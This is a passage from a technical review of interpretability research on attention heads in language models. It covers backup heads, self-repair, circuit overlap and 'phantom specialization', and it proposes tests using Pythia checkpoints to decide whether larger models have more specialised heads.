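| Llama 3 8B | 1,024 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 672 | 30% |

By this measure, the work is more spread out in the larger Qwen2.5 model but less so in the larger Qwen3 model. Qwen2.5 7B looks about as distributed as Gemma 2 9B, so the split between families is less clear than Bhardia and colleagues suggest. Their conclusion is also based on where in the network the answer first becomes readable, which these shares don't measure.

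### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation can hide a role if other components compensate, as they did when Wang and colleagues removed the movers in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes this compensation to two kinds of head. Backup heads attend less to a name when the movers already predict it, so removing the movers makes them attend to it more and raise its logit. Negative heads attend to the name less once the movers are gone, so they lower its logit less.

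Only the backup heads copy the name as the name movers do, while the negative heads compensate by opposing the answer less. GPT-2 small therefore has three heads that copy the name, or eleven if the eight backup heads are counted.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed it in factual recall, where removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. Their models were trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout would be an obvious explanation for spare components, but self-repair in these models must have another cause.

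Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They started with a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. They then replaced that output with one from an unrelated text and measured how far the logit actually changed:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

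Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, especially for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens, the correct logit even rose after they removed a head that had been supporting it. A head's average importance can therefore hide large differences between texts.

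Some self-repair involves no other head. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final residual-stream vector, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head's output often makes this vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else in the model changes, the change in the logit is

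$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if the correct logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The rescaling alone offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel when that head is removed. A small drop after ablation therefore doesn't prove that the model has a spare head.

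The type of ablation also affects the result. For one head in Pythia 160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. When they replaced the head's output with one from another text, rescaling amplified the remaining output on 91% of these tokens, compared with all of them when they set the head's output to zero. Comparisons of redundancy across model sizes should therefore use the same type of ablation.

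Self-repair can also make two ways of counting heads disagree. Suppose ten heads have the same role:

| How the ten heads work | Heads needed to keep 80% of the effect | Heads to remove to lose 80% of it | Loss from removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies a tenth of the effect | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| Any one can supply all of it | 1 | 10 | None |

Tigges and colleagues measured how much of a model is needed to preserve performance, while Venkatesh measured how much must be removed before the model fails. Backup heads raise Venkatesh's count but not the size of the smallest working circuit. So if the larger Pythia circuits contain more heads for the same role, those heads probably share the work rather than serving only as backups.

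Removing one head at a time would miss the spare heads in the second row. If larger models have more spares, this method will underestimate heads per role most in the largest models. A role could then seem to fade with size when larger models actually have more copies of it.

### Redundant or more abstract heads

*Start Making Sense(s)* measured the 30-fold difference in ablation damage between Pythia 14M and Pythia 410M on a task in which models use one word to interpret another, such as "marinated" or "friendly" before "lamb". The task tests whether a model's vectors for "lamb" differ more between two sentences when people judge the word's meanings in them to be less related. The share of the variation in human judgements that the vectors explain ($R^2$) reached 0.15 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger one.

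The researchers selected heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the informative one, two in the smaller model and six in the larger. They zeroed the matrices that determine where those heads attend. This lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than doing the same to control heads in the smaller model, and by 0.001 more in the larger. In the larger model's best layer, the selected heads mattered no more than the controls.

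The gap could be due to redundancy, with several heads in the larger model performing overlapping functions. But much of it could also come from the difference in the number of heads. Pythia 14M has 24 heads and Pythia 410M has 384, so if the work were spread evenly over all heads, losing one would do 16 times as much damage in the smaller model.

The two figures were also measured at different layers. The smaller model's figure comes from layer 3, which contains the ablated heads, so it was measured before any later layer could compensate. The larger model's figure is an average over all layers, most of which come after the ablated heads. The damage in the larger model was clearest in the first twelve layers and indistinguishable from the controls in the last ones. This pattern fits self-repair, but it doesn't show whether other heads did the repairing.

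The study's other explanation is abstraction, meaning that heads in the larger model perform a more general function. The researchers changed the sentences to test whether the same heads would still attend to the informative word. When they inserted "kind of" before the ambiguous noun, one of the two heads in Pythia 14M attended instead to the word just before the noun. When the informative word was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", a mostly different set of heads responded. Several heads in Pythia 410M attended to the informative word in all these cases.

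Abstraction alone doesn't explain why ablation did less damage in the larger model, because removing one general head that had replaced several narrow ones should do more damage. The results make more sense if Pythia 410M has several general heads that can compensate when another is removed, which would combine both explanations. This would also complicate the idea that larger models narrow each head's role, because a general head responds to a wider range of sentences but could still have a single role.

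Previous-token heads, which are simpler, show a similar difference between small and large models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott measured attention to the previous token across nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, which had 14 to 410 million parameters. In the larger models, this behaviour appeared earlier and developed faster, and the strongest individual heads attended more to the previous token.

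The higher peak could mean that the larger models' heads are more specialised, but it could also come from having more heads. If each head had a 1% chance of becoming a very strong previous-token head, a model with 24 heads would have at least one 21% of the time, and a model with 384 heads would have one 98% of the time. We would also need the scores of all the heads, not just the highest one, to tell how many share the role.

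## Whether different heads do different work

Low overlap between the circuits for two tasks counts as specialisation only if the heads that differ do different work. Two tasks may rely on different heads that have the same role. A circuit-finding method may also pick different heads with that role each time it runs, which lowers the overlap even between two circuits for the same task.

### Phantom specialization in five Pythia models

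In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much circuits can differ when the task stays the same. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and must predict the target. The conditions differed only in how common the words were.

They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data and gave each band the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they sampled three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC removes a connection if replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the model's output. Here, the corrupted prompts had random words in place of the five repeated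 ones.

The circuits looked specialised. In all five models, circuits for the same band had more connections in common than circuits for different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. The table gives overlap as a Jaccard index of connections, averaged over pairs of circuits:

| Model | Heads | Same band | Different bands | Ratio | Connections found in all five conditions | Transfer efficiency |
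|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.96 | 74% | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.95 | 51% | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 36% | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.97 | 39% | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.95 | 27% | 97% |

Transfer efficiency measures whether the differences matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions share. They added the connections that ACDC had found for only one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions:

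$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band itself}}$$

If the added connections helped only on their own band, the efficiency would be close to zero. In Pythia 1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The same number of random connections added only one point. The circuits differ in structure but not reliably in function, a mismatch that Bayat Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization".

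Most band-specific connections are also unstable. Only 1–2% appeared in all three runs for their band, compared with 57–82% of the connections shared by all conditions. They are unnecessary if the shared core is defined less strictly. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and a full circuit.

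These results make sense if the model has several routes for the same information. ACDC has to keep one route but can discard the rest, and small differences between prompts determine which one it keeps. Every circuit then contains a working route, but the strict intersection of the circuits may contain none. Adding almost any of the kept routes to the intersection makes it work, whichever band the route came from.

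### The trend with model size

Larger models appear more specialised mostly because their circuits are less repeatable. The share of connections found in all five conditions falls from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest, but overlap between runs on the same band falls almost as fast as overlap between bands. The ratio of the two overlaps stays between 0.95 and 0.97.

Two pairs of models show how this could mislead a test of the two explanations. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B both have 384 heads, yet overlap between bands is lower in the larger model (0.366 against 0.430). Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B have 144 and 128 heads, and again the model with more parameters has less overlap. Without the repeated runs, this would look like good evidence for the specialisation explanation, because overlap falls without any increase in the number of heads. Circuit size also differs, as ACDC kept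 about 3,500 connections in Pythia 410M and about 2,300 in Pythia 1.4B.

In GPT-2 XL, the lists of heads for IOI and Colored Objects did not overlap. Merullo and colleagues extracted only one circuit per task, so we can't compare this result with the overlap between two IOI lists from different sets of prompts.

### Limits of the copying study

The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands got 92% of answers right on the two more common bands, while circuits for the common bands got only 72% right on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. One mechanism with an optional part would produce this pattern, and a mechanism that needs more of its routes for difficult inputs could too.

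Band-specific connections also helped their own band 2–3 percentage points more than the other bands, a significant difference in all five models. The difference disappeared when the researchers set removed signals to zero, which they take as evidence that it came from the ablation method. However, zeroing damaged the three largest models so badly that the added connections raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, leaving little to compare. When the researchers replaced removed signals with averages, the gap in those three models was 5–7 points but not statistically significant. A small functional difference between the bands therefore remains possible.

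The study compares circuits by their connections, but the circuits differ much less in their heads. With only the connections common to all five conditions, Pythia 1.4B gets just 12% of answers right. Accuracy rises to about 97% if the heads and MLPs those connections come from keep all their outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that evaluating whole components can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete. The result also means that nearly all the components needed for the task are common to the five conditions. All 25 heads with the induction pattern in this model belong to the shared core. The band-specific connections come disproportionately from attention sinks and from heads that spread their attention over many tokens.

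The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement and found transfer efficiencies of 94–99%. But the conditions in each experiment are versions of a single task, so it would be surprising if they needed different mechanisms. The results show that circuits can look different without doing different work, but not that this is true of the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects, since those tasks differ in more than vocabulary.

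### Removing another task's circuit

Li and Subramani compared six dissimilar tasks. For each task, they scored every head and MLP on 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% for each prompt. A task's circuit consists of the components that were kept for at least half of the prompts. They set all of a circuit's components to zero and measured accuracy on every task.

The specificity gap is the extra harm from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's. It averaged 0.7 percentage points with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and 5.4 points with relevance patching (RelP). With RelP, the gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models but between −1 and 1 in the two Llama models and Qwen3 4B.

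The gap is small largely because the circuits share MLPs, especially the circuits found with EAP-IG. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and every task's EAP-IG circuit contains at least 19 of them. Removing any of the six circuits therefore disables most of the model's MLPs. We would expect this to make accuracy collapse on every task, even if each task had its own attention heads.

Li and Subramani don't report an overlap for heads alone, but we can estimate one from their circuit sizes in Llama 3.2 3B. The EAP-IG circuit for addition has 57 components, consisting of all 28 MLPs in the model and 29 of its 672 heads. It shares an average of 26 components with another task's circuit. Those other circuits contain about 18 MLPs on average, all of which must also be in the addition circuit. That leaves about 8 shared heads:

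| Addition and another task, Llama 3.2 3B | Shared on average | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 26 | 0.29 |
| Heads only | about 8 | 0.13 |

Random lists of the same length would share 1.7 heads, so the overlap is well above chance but less than half of what the full circuits suggest. The overlap is larger for some other tasks, such as the harder set of science questions, where the same reasoning gives 16 to 18 shared heads out of 39. This is partly because one of the other five tasks is an easier set from the same benchmark.

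These heads could still be either general or specific, because Li and Subramani never removed the heads without the MLPs. In their closest test, they removed only the components found in one task's circuit but not another's, using stricter circuits made up of components that ranked in the top 10% on every prompt. When they removed the components exclusive to addition, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on the rest about as much as on the task itself, or more. Belonging to only one task's circuit was therefore a poor guide to which task needed a component.

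Two tasks can both need the same MLP but rely on different neurons among the thousands it contains. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the specificity gap rose to 29 points with EAP-IG and 27 with RelP. Overlap between tasks fell almost to zero, except between the two sets of science questions. Different tasks could likewise rely on different parts of a head with several roles. The neuron circuits were less stable, however. The neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

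### Scoring methods and ties

Changing the scoring method altered Li and Subramani's circuits more than changing the task did. The circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23.

Both methods are variants of attribution patching. EAP-IG averages ordinary gradients at several points between the prompts. RelP modifies the gradient calculation and treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't count a head's effect on where later heads attend. The inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work through this effect, so RelP may underrate them. The methods also differ in how much importance they assign to MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B, heads make up at most 17% of any EAP-IG circuit but 39–81% of the RelP circuits.

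In the Pythia copying study, the methods disagreed more as model size increased. EAP-IG and ACDC circuits with the same number of connections had a Jaccard index of 0.60 in the smallest model and 0.28 in the largest. At that circuit size, the EAP-IG circuit in Pythia 1.4B got 2% of answers right, compared with 88% for ACDC. A comparison that used a precise method for small models and one that needs less compute for large models could therefore find a difference between the models that came from the methods.

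Ties can distort overlap in the other direction. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for the highest score on two rankings. A program that breaks ties by head number will put the same ten heads on both top-ten lists. If it breaks them at random for each list, the lists will share one head on average.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with 1,024 small heads to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with a sparse one, in which 75% of the weights were zero. They ranked heads by the number of routing connections each had in the extracted circuit, and many heads tied.

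With ties broken by numerical order, the two models' top-ten lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.67 on successful predictions and 0.55 on near misses. With ties broken at random, both figures fell to about 0.03. For successful predictions, this meant that the lists went from sharing about eight heads out of ten to sharing roughly half a head on average, although the circuits and scores had not changed. In a separate analysis that scored individual weights and produced no ties at the cutoff, the overlap was almost exactly what would be expected by chance.

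Sheng and Fu compared two models on the same set of tasks, so their figures don't measure how much two tasks overlap within one model. But any ranking of heads by whole-number counts carries the same risk of ties. Patching effects are continuous and rarely tie, so ties probably don't explain the shared movers in GPT-2 large.

### Attention patterns and causal importance

Many studies identify a head's role from where it attends, which is quicker than ablating every head. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether heads with a role's attention pattern are also the ones that causally matter for the task, using indirect object identification (IOI) in three models with about 1 billion active parameters.

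To find possible movers, Xu divided each head's attention to the indirect object by its attention to the subject at the last token. To find possible inhibition heads, Xu looked for heads that attended mostly to the subject. The next step was to replace the outputs of the five strongest heads of each type with their averages. As a control, Xu did the same to ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for the random sets in brackets:

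| Model | Accuracy before | Strongest mover's attention ratio | Mover-pattern heads removed | Inhibition-pattern heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90% | 19.9 | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) |
| OLMo 1B | 88% | 4.3 | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 59% | 7.7 | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

The head with the clearest mover pattern is in Pythia 1B. It attends to the right name about 20 times as much as to the wrong one. Yet when Xu removed that head and the next four strongest, accuracy rose by 7 points. The rise is only about one standard deviation above the random result, so it may not be a real improvement, but there is no sign that the model needs these heads. In OLMoE, heads with a weaker pattern did matter.

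The choice of measure affects the answer too. Removing the inhibition-pattern heads in OLMoE cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, but it hardly changed accuracy because the model still gave the right name the higher logit.

A group of heads can matter even if removing it alone has little effect. When Xu removed the mover-pattern and inhibition-pattern heads of Pythia 1B together, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with the 26 points expected from adding the separate effects, and the model slightly preferred the wrong name. Each group may partly compensate for the loss of the other, a form of the self-repair that also makes backup heads hard to detect.

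This limits what we can learn from role overlap. A head can score high on Yin and Steinhardt's induction measure and still contribute little to any real task. If a larger model has more heads with a clean induction pattern, its roles may be better separated, or it may have more heads that show the pattern without affecting the output.

### The cross-ablation test

A claim that two sets of heads are specialised therefore needs a test in which removing the heads for role A harms A and spares B, while removing the heads for role B harms B and spares A. We can call this a cross-ablation test. Suppose a model's top-ten lists for two roles have no heads in common. The same zero overlap could accompany either of these results, given as drops in accuracy in percentage points:

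| Heads removed | True specialisation: drop in A | True specialisation: drop in B | Apparent specialisation: drop in A | Apparent specialisation: drop in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's ten heads | 60 | 3 | 40 | 37 |
| B's ten heads | 4 | 55 | 38 | 42 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the heads are truly specialised, each set matters almost entirely for its own role. The specialisation is only apparent if both roles need both sets and their lists of top-ranked heads differ just because of small differences in importance.

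If $D_{ij}$ is the drop in role $j$ after removing the heads for role $i$, the average specificity is

$$S = \frac{(D_{AA} - D_{BA}) + (D_{BB} - D_{AB})}{2}$$

This is 54 points in the true case and 3.5 in the apparent one. With only two tasks, it equals Li and Subramani's specificity gap averaged over both tasks.

The average can hide a one-sided result. If removing A's heads lowered the score on A by 60 points and on B by 50, while removing B's heads lowered A by 5 and B by 55, $S$ would be 30, even though A's heads were clearly doing work for both roles. All four numbers matter, and so does the comparison with random heads, because removing any ten heads from an important layer may lower scores somewhat.

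Both halves of the test are needed because some tasks are harder to disrupt than others. If the model still performs B after A's heads are removed, B may not use those heads, or the model's margin on B may be large enough that losing them causes no errors. Removing B's own heads shows whether B can be disrupted at all.

Sheng and Fu's results include one half of such a test. Some of their proofs need one rule and others combine several. In a sparse model, they removed the components that belonged to a combined proof's circuit but not to the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from 98–100% to 30–94%, depending on the proof type, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. This suggests that the components help combine rules, but combined proofs are also harder, so they may be easier to disrupt. The reverse test isn't possible because combined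 proofs also need the single rules, so removing the components for those rules should harm both kinds of proof. The components were individual attention channels and MLP neurons, not whole heads.

If A's heads and B's heads are redundant, so that either set can perform both roles alone, removing one set would do little harm. The test would correctly find no specialisation, but the heads might look unimportant. A further ablation that removes both sets together would show that the model depends on them, as it did for the two groups in Pythia 1B.

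The test can also give a false positive if it compares tasks instead of roles. Suppose heads 1 and 2 copy names in one task and heads 3 and 4 copy colours in another. Removing each pair would harm only its own task, even though all four heads copy. To tell whether their roles differ, a researcher would have to feed each pair the other task's inputs and check what it does. This check showed that some IOI heads in GPT-2 XL act as movers on both tasks.

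Bayat Makou and colleagues used cross-ablation to confirm that their methods can detect real specialisation. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Seven models learned to do both. In six of those, removing all the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

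The researchers then extracted circuits from these six models using the same procedure as the copying study. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, so the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This suggests the method can detect separate mechanisms, so a failure to do so probably doesn't explain the high transfer between frequency bands. But this control separates attention from MLPs, which is probably easier than separating one group of heads from another.

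The closest result for two groups of heads comes from Kapl and colleagues, who found that function vector heads mattered more for example-based tasks and induction heads mattered more for longer contexts. The effects cross over as the test requires, but less harm to the other function does not mean that function was spared. Even a clear pass would show only that the heads do separate work, which could result from either more heads or narrower training.

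## Tests on models that already exist

The two explanations make different predictions when a model gains parameters without gaining heads. In most model families, parameter and head counts increase together, but the Pythia family includes two pairs of models that differ in size but have equal head counts, and a larger model with only a third as many heads as a smaller one. Researchers could therefore test the explanations without training new models.

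Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed the Pythia models for comparisons across model size and training time. They trained every model on 300 billion tokens of the same data in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints of each. The parameter counts below exclude the embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Total head dimension is the number of heads times the dimension of each head.

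| Model | Layers | Heads | Head dimension | Total head dimension | Width of residual stream | Parameters without embeddings | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 384 | 64 | 24,576 | 1,024 | 302 million | 0.00030 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 128 | 256 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 806 million | 0.00030 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 384 | 128 | 49,152 | 2,048 | 1.21 billion | 0.00020 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 1,024 | 80 | 81,920 | 2,560 | 2.52 billion | 0.00016 |
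| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 6.44 billion | 0.00012 |

### Three contrasts

Pythia 1.4B has four times as many parameters as Pythia 410M, but the same number of layers and heads. If head count determines overlap, overlap should be the same in both models. If better training narrows each head's role, overlap should be lower in the 1.4B model, assuming it reaches a lower loss.

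Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B allow the same test, since each has 1,024 heads but the larger model has 2.6 times as many parameters. A difference that appears in both pairs is less likely to be an accident of one model.

Pythia 410M and 1B provide a sharper test because the explanations predict opposite changes. The 1B model has 2.7 times as many parameters but only 128 heads. The earlier example, with 30 roles of 8 heads each, had 240 head–role pairs. The 410M model has enough heads for each pair to have its own, while the 1B model would need an average of at least 1.88 roles per head. The capacity explanation therefore predicts more overlap in the 1B model, and the specialisation explanation predicts less.

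The three smaller models in the table can also be ranked by overlap. If head count matters, 410M and 1.4B should have equal overlap and 1B should have more. If training matters, overlap should fall steadily from 410M to 1B to 1.4B.

These predictions change if capacity means total head dimension. By that count, the 1B model has a third more capacity than the 410M model, so the capacity explanation predicts less overlap in the 1B model instead of more. The 1.4B model has twice the capacity of the 410M model, and the 6.9B model has 1.6 times that of the 2.8B model. The capacity explanation then predicts a difference in the same direction as the specialisation explanation for all three contrasts. The contrasts can test whether head count determines overlap, but they can't separate the effect of better training from that of more dimensions.

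### Depth, head dimension and other differences

The pairs with equal head counts also have equal depth, but Pythia 1B has eight fewer layers than Pythia 410M. A deeper model can separate roles by placing them in different layers, as GPT-2 XL largely did with its heads for IOI and Colored Objects. Fewer layers could therefore raise overlap in the 1B model. Its wider heads could also raise overlap, because a head with 256 dimensions can hold two roles with less interference than a head with 64.

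More overlap in Pythia 1B would therefore have at least three possible causes: fewer heads, fewer layers or wider heads. Less overlap would be stronger evidence because it would occur despite all three. It would suggest that head count is not the main cause, although it could still come from the 1B model's larger total head dimension or wider residual stream.

Head dimension also rises within the equal-head pairs, from 64 to 128 and from 80 to 128. If wider heads tend to take on more roles, the increase could cancel out a narrowing caused by training, leaving no change, which is also what the capacity explanation predicts. Head dimension may also affect the strength of function vectors, so the comparison should include several other roles.

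A wider residual stream could also lower overlap, but researchers could hold width fixed by comparing Pythia 1B and 1.4B. The 1.4B model has three times as many heads and 50% more parameters, so both explanations predict less overlap in it, and this pair can't separate them on its own. But if overlap fell sharply between 1B and 1.4B and didn't differ between 410M and 1.4B, which have the same number of heads, that would favour head count.

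The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, is the same for 410M and 1B but differs within both pairs of models with the same number of heads. No two models in the family differ in only one way.

### Counting roles without a cut-off

A top-2% list has eight heads in Pythia 410M but only three in Pythia 1B. One shared head would therefore be 13% of a list in the 410M model and 33% in the 1B model, which would look like the rise in overlap that the capacity explanation predicts, even though the number of shared heads is the same. Because the lists are so short, the lack of overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found in Pythia 1B is also weak evidence about capacity.

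Yin and Steinhardt found that the average induction score of the top 2% of heads fell slightly with model size, while the highest score rose slightly. The average may have fallen simply because the top 2% grows from one head to 24 across their models, and the longer lists include weaker heads.

Correlating two scores across all heads doesn't solve the problem either, because many heads score low on both. These heads can make two roles look related even if different heads perform them, so Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on the correlation.

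A better measure uses the size of every head's effect. A researcher can ablate each head in turn and record how much each role suffers. Some roles produce larger changes than others, so the researcher should first divide each effect by the total for that role across all heads. For one head, let $e_r$ be the share of its effects that falls on role $r$, so that the shares sum to one. Then

$$\text{roles per head} = \frac{1}{\sum_r e_r^2}$$

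A head that affects only one role gets a value of 1. Two shares of 0.5 give $1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2$, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give $1/(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22$. A small side effect therefore adds much less than a full second role.

The same formula gives heads per role. For one role, let $f_h$ be the share of the total effect that comes from head $h$:

$$\text{heads per role} = \frac{1}{\sum_h f_h^2}$$

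Ten heads with equal effects give a value of 10. If one head supplies half of the effect and ten others supply 5% each, the value is only 3.6.

A model with four heads and two roles shows both measures:

| Head | Share of role A | Share of role B | Roles per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| **Heads per role** | **2.6** | **1.9** | |

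Role overlap can use the same shares. If $a_h$ and $b_h$ are head $h$'s shares of roles A and B, the overlap is

$$\sum_h \min(a_h, b_h)$$

In this example, the continuous measure is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, and computing it doesn't require choosing a list length. Lists of the top two heads would show no overlap, while lists of the top three would share two heads.

An average over heads should give more weight to heads with larger effects. Otherwise a nearly idle head with two tiny, equal effects would count as much as an important head with two roles. In the example, weighting lowers the average from 1.4 to 1.32.

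Small measurement errors can also distort the results, especially in models with many heads. Suppose ten heads each have an effect of 1 on a role and all other heads have no effect, but noise makes each of those others appear to have an effect of 0.05. The true number of heads per role is 10, but the formula gives a much higher value:

| Heads in the model | True heads per role | Measured heads per role |
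|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10 | 25 |
| 384 | 10 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 294 |

Comparing the heads' raw effects across models with different head counts would be unreliable, because measurement error would look like strong evidence that larger models use more heads for the same role. A researcher can reduce this error by measuring the effects on two separate sets of prompts and setting to zero any effect that doesn't recur.

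The measure also depends on which roles the researcher tests. If the researcher tests four roles, no head can score above four, and any other roles a head has aren't counted. Two models being compared need the same list of roles and the same type of ablation. Ablating one head at a time can still miss heads that have backups, so cross-ablation of whole groups is a useful check.

### Overlap across checkpoints

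A model's head count, head dimension, depth and width stay the same throughout training, so if roles per head fall between two checkpoints, extra capacity can't be the reason. Comparing checkpoints is therefore the best existing test of whether training narrows heads. Unlike the three contrasts, it can separate the specialisation explanation from the version of the capacity explanation based on total head dimension.

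The specialisation explanation predicts that the average number of roles per working head will fall once a set of roles has formed. The capacity explanation predicts that it will stay the same, or rise if the model learns new roles.

Overlap between induction heads and function vector heads is zero until the function vector heads appear, around step 16,000 in Pythia, so a comparison should start there. That leaves 128 checkpoints, one for every thousand steps. Reporting the whole curve is better than reporting just two points, because a head that switches roles may have both for a while.

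Researchers should rescore all heads at every checkpoint. In Pythia 14M, *Start Making Sense(s)* found that removing one head harmed the model's handling of ambiguous words mainly early in training, while removing another did so mainly later, a pattern the paper calls "passing the baton". A researcher who tracked only the heads that mattered at the end would miss the earlier ones and undercount the heads that had the role.

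Later checkpoints aren't always better trained, at least in small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that average accuracy dropped between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 in the Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. The test is therefore easier to interpret in models with at least 410 million parameters.

The learning rate also falls during training. If the number of roles per head levelled off near the end, the heads might have finished specialising, or the updates might have become too small to change them much. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect grammatical and other linguistic information in the models' vectors, and the amount those classifiers changed from one checkpoint to the next roughly followed the learning rate.

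A fall in roles per head within one model would show that training can narrow heads, but the specialisation explanation also requires a larger fall in larger models. Pythia 410M and 1.4B suit this comparison because they have equal head counts and were trained on the same text at every step. Comparing the change in roles per head between the two models would remove any difference already present at the starting checkpoint.

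Some changes may occur only late in training and only in larger models. Biderman and colleagues found one example outside attention heads. After step 65,000, the accuracy of models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. The effect was largely absent in smaller models. A comparison of attention heads that stopped halfway through training could miss a similar difference between larger and smaller models.

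Tigges and colleagues already have much of the data for a checkpoint test. They extracted circuits for four tasks throughout training in six Pythia models, including 410M, 1B and 1.4B. They compared each circuit with its own earlier and final versions, but did not report the overlap between different tasks' circuits. Two of the tasks are grammatical and depend mostly on MLPs, so the other two, IOI and Greater Than, are the most useful pair for studying attention heads. Heads can gain or lose a role abruptly, so the test should average overlap over several neighbouring checkpoints.

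### Small and large models at equal loss

Another way to separate the explanations is to compare models that predict text equally well. A researcher would take the final checkpoint of Pythia 410M and the checkpoint of Pythia 2.8B with the closest loss on unseen text, which would come before the end of the larger model's training. The larger model has 2.7 times as many heads, so the capacity explanation predicts that each of its heads has fewer roles. If only the quality of training matters, the two models should have about the same number of roles per head.

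The same comparison between 410M and 1.4B also keeps head count fixed. At equal loss, the specialisation explanation and the capacity explanation based on head count both predict no difference in roles per head. Only the capacity explanation based on total head dimension predicts fewer roles per head in the 1.4B model. If the final models differed but the difference disappeared at equal loss, that would suggest it came from better training rather than from extra dimensions.

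At the checkpoint where its loss matches the smaller model's, the larger model has seen less text and its learning rate has not fallen as far. Timing could be an even bigger problem, because function vector heads appear near step 16,000 in every size of Pythia. If the larger model reaches the target loss before then, it will show little overlap between induction heads and function vector heads only because the function vector heads haven't formed yet. Roles that form earlier, such as moving names and detecting repeats, are safer to test.

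Models with the same average loss can also differ on individual tasks. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest. The 6.9-billion-parameter model learned it more slowly, about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B could therefore have equal loss at an early checkpoint but perform differently on IOI. A careful comparison would also match the models on task performance, or at least report it.

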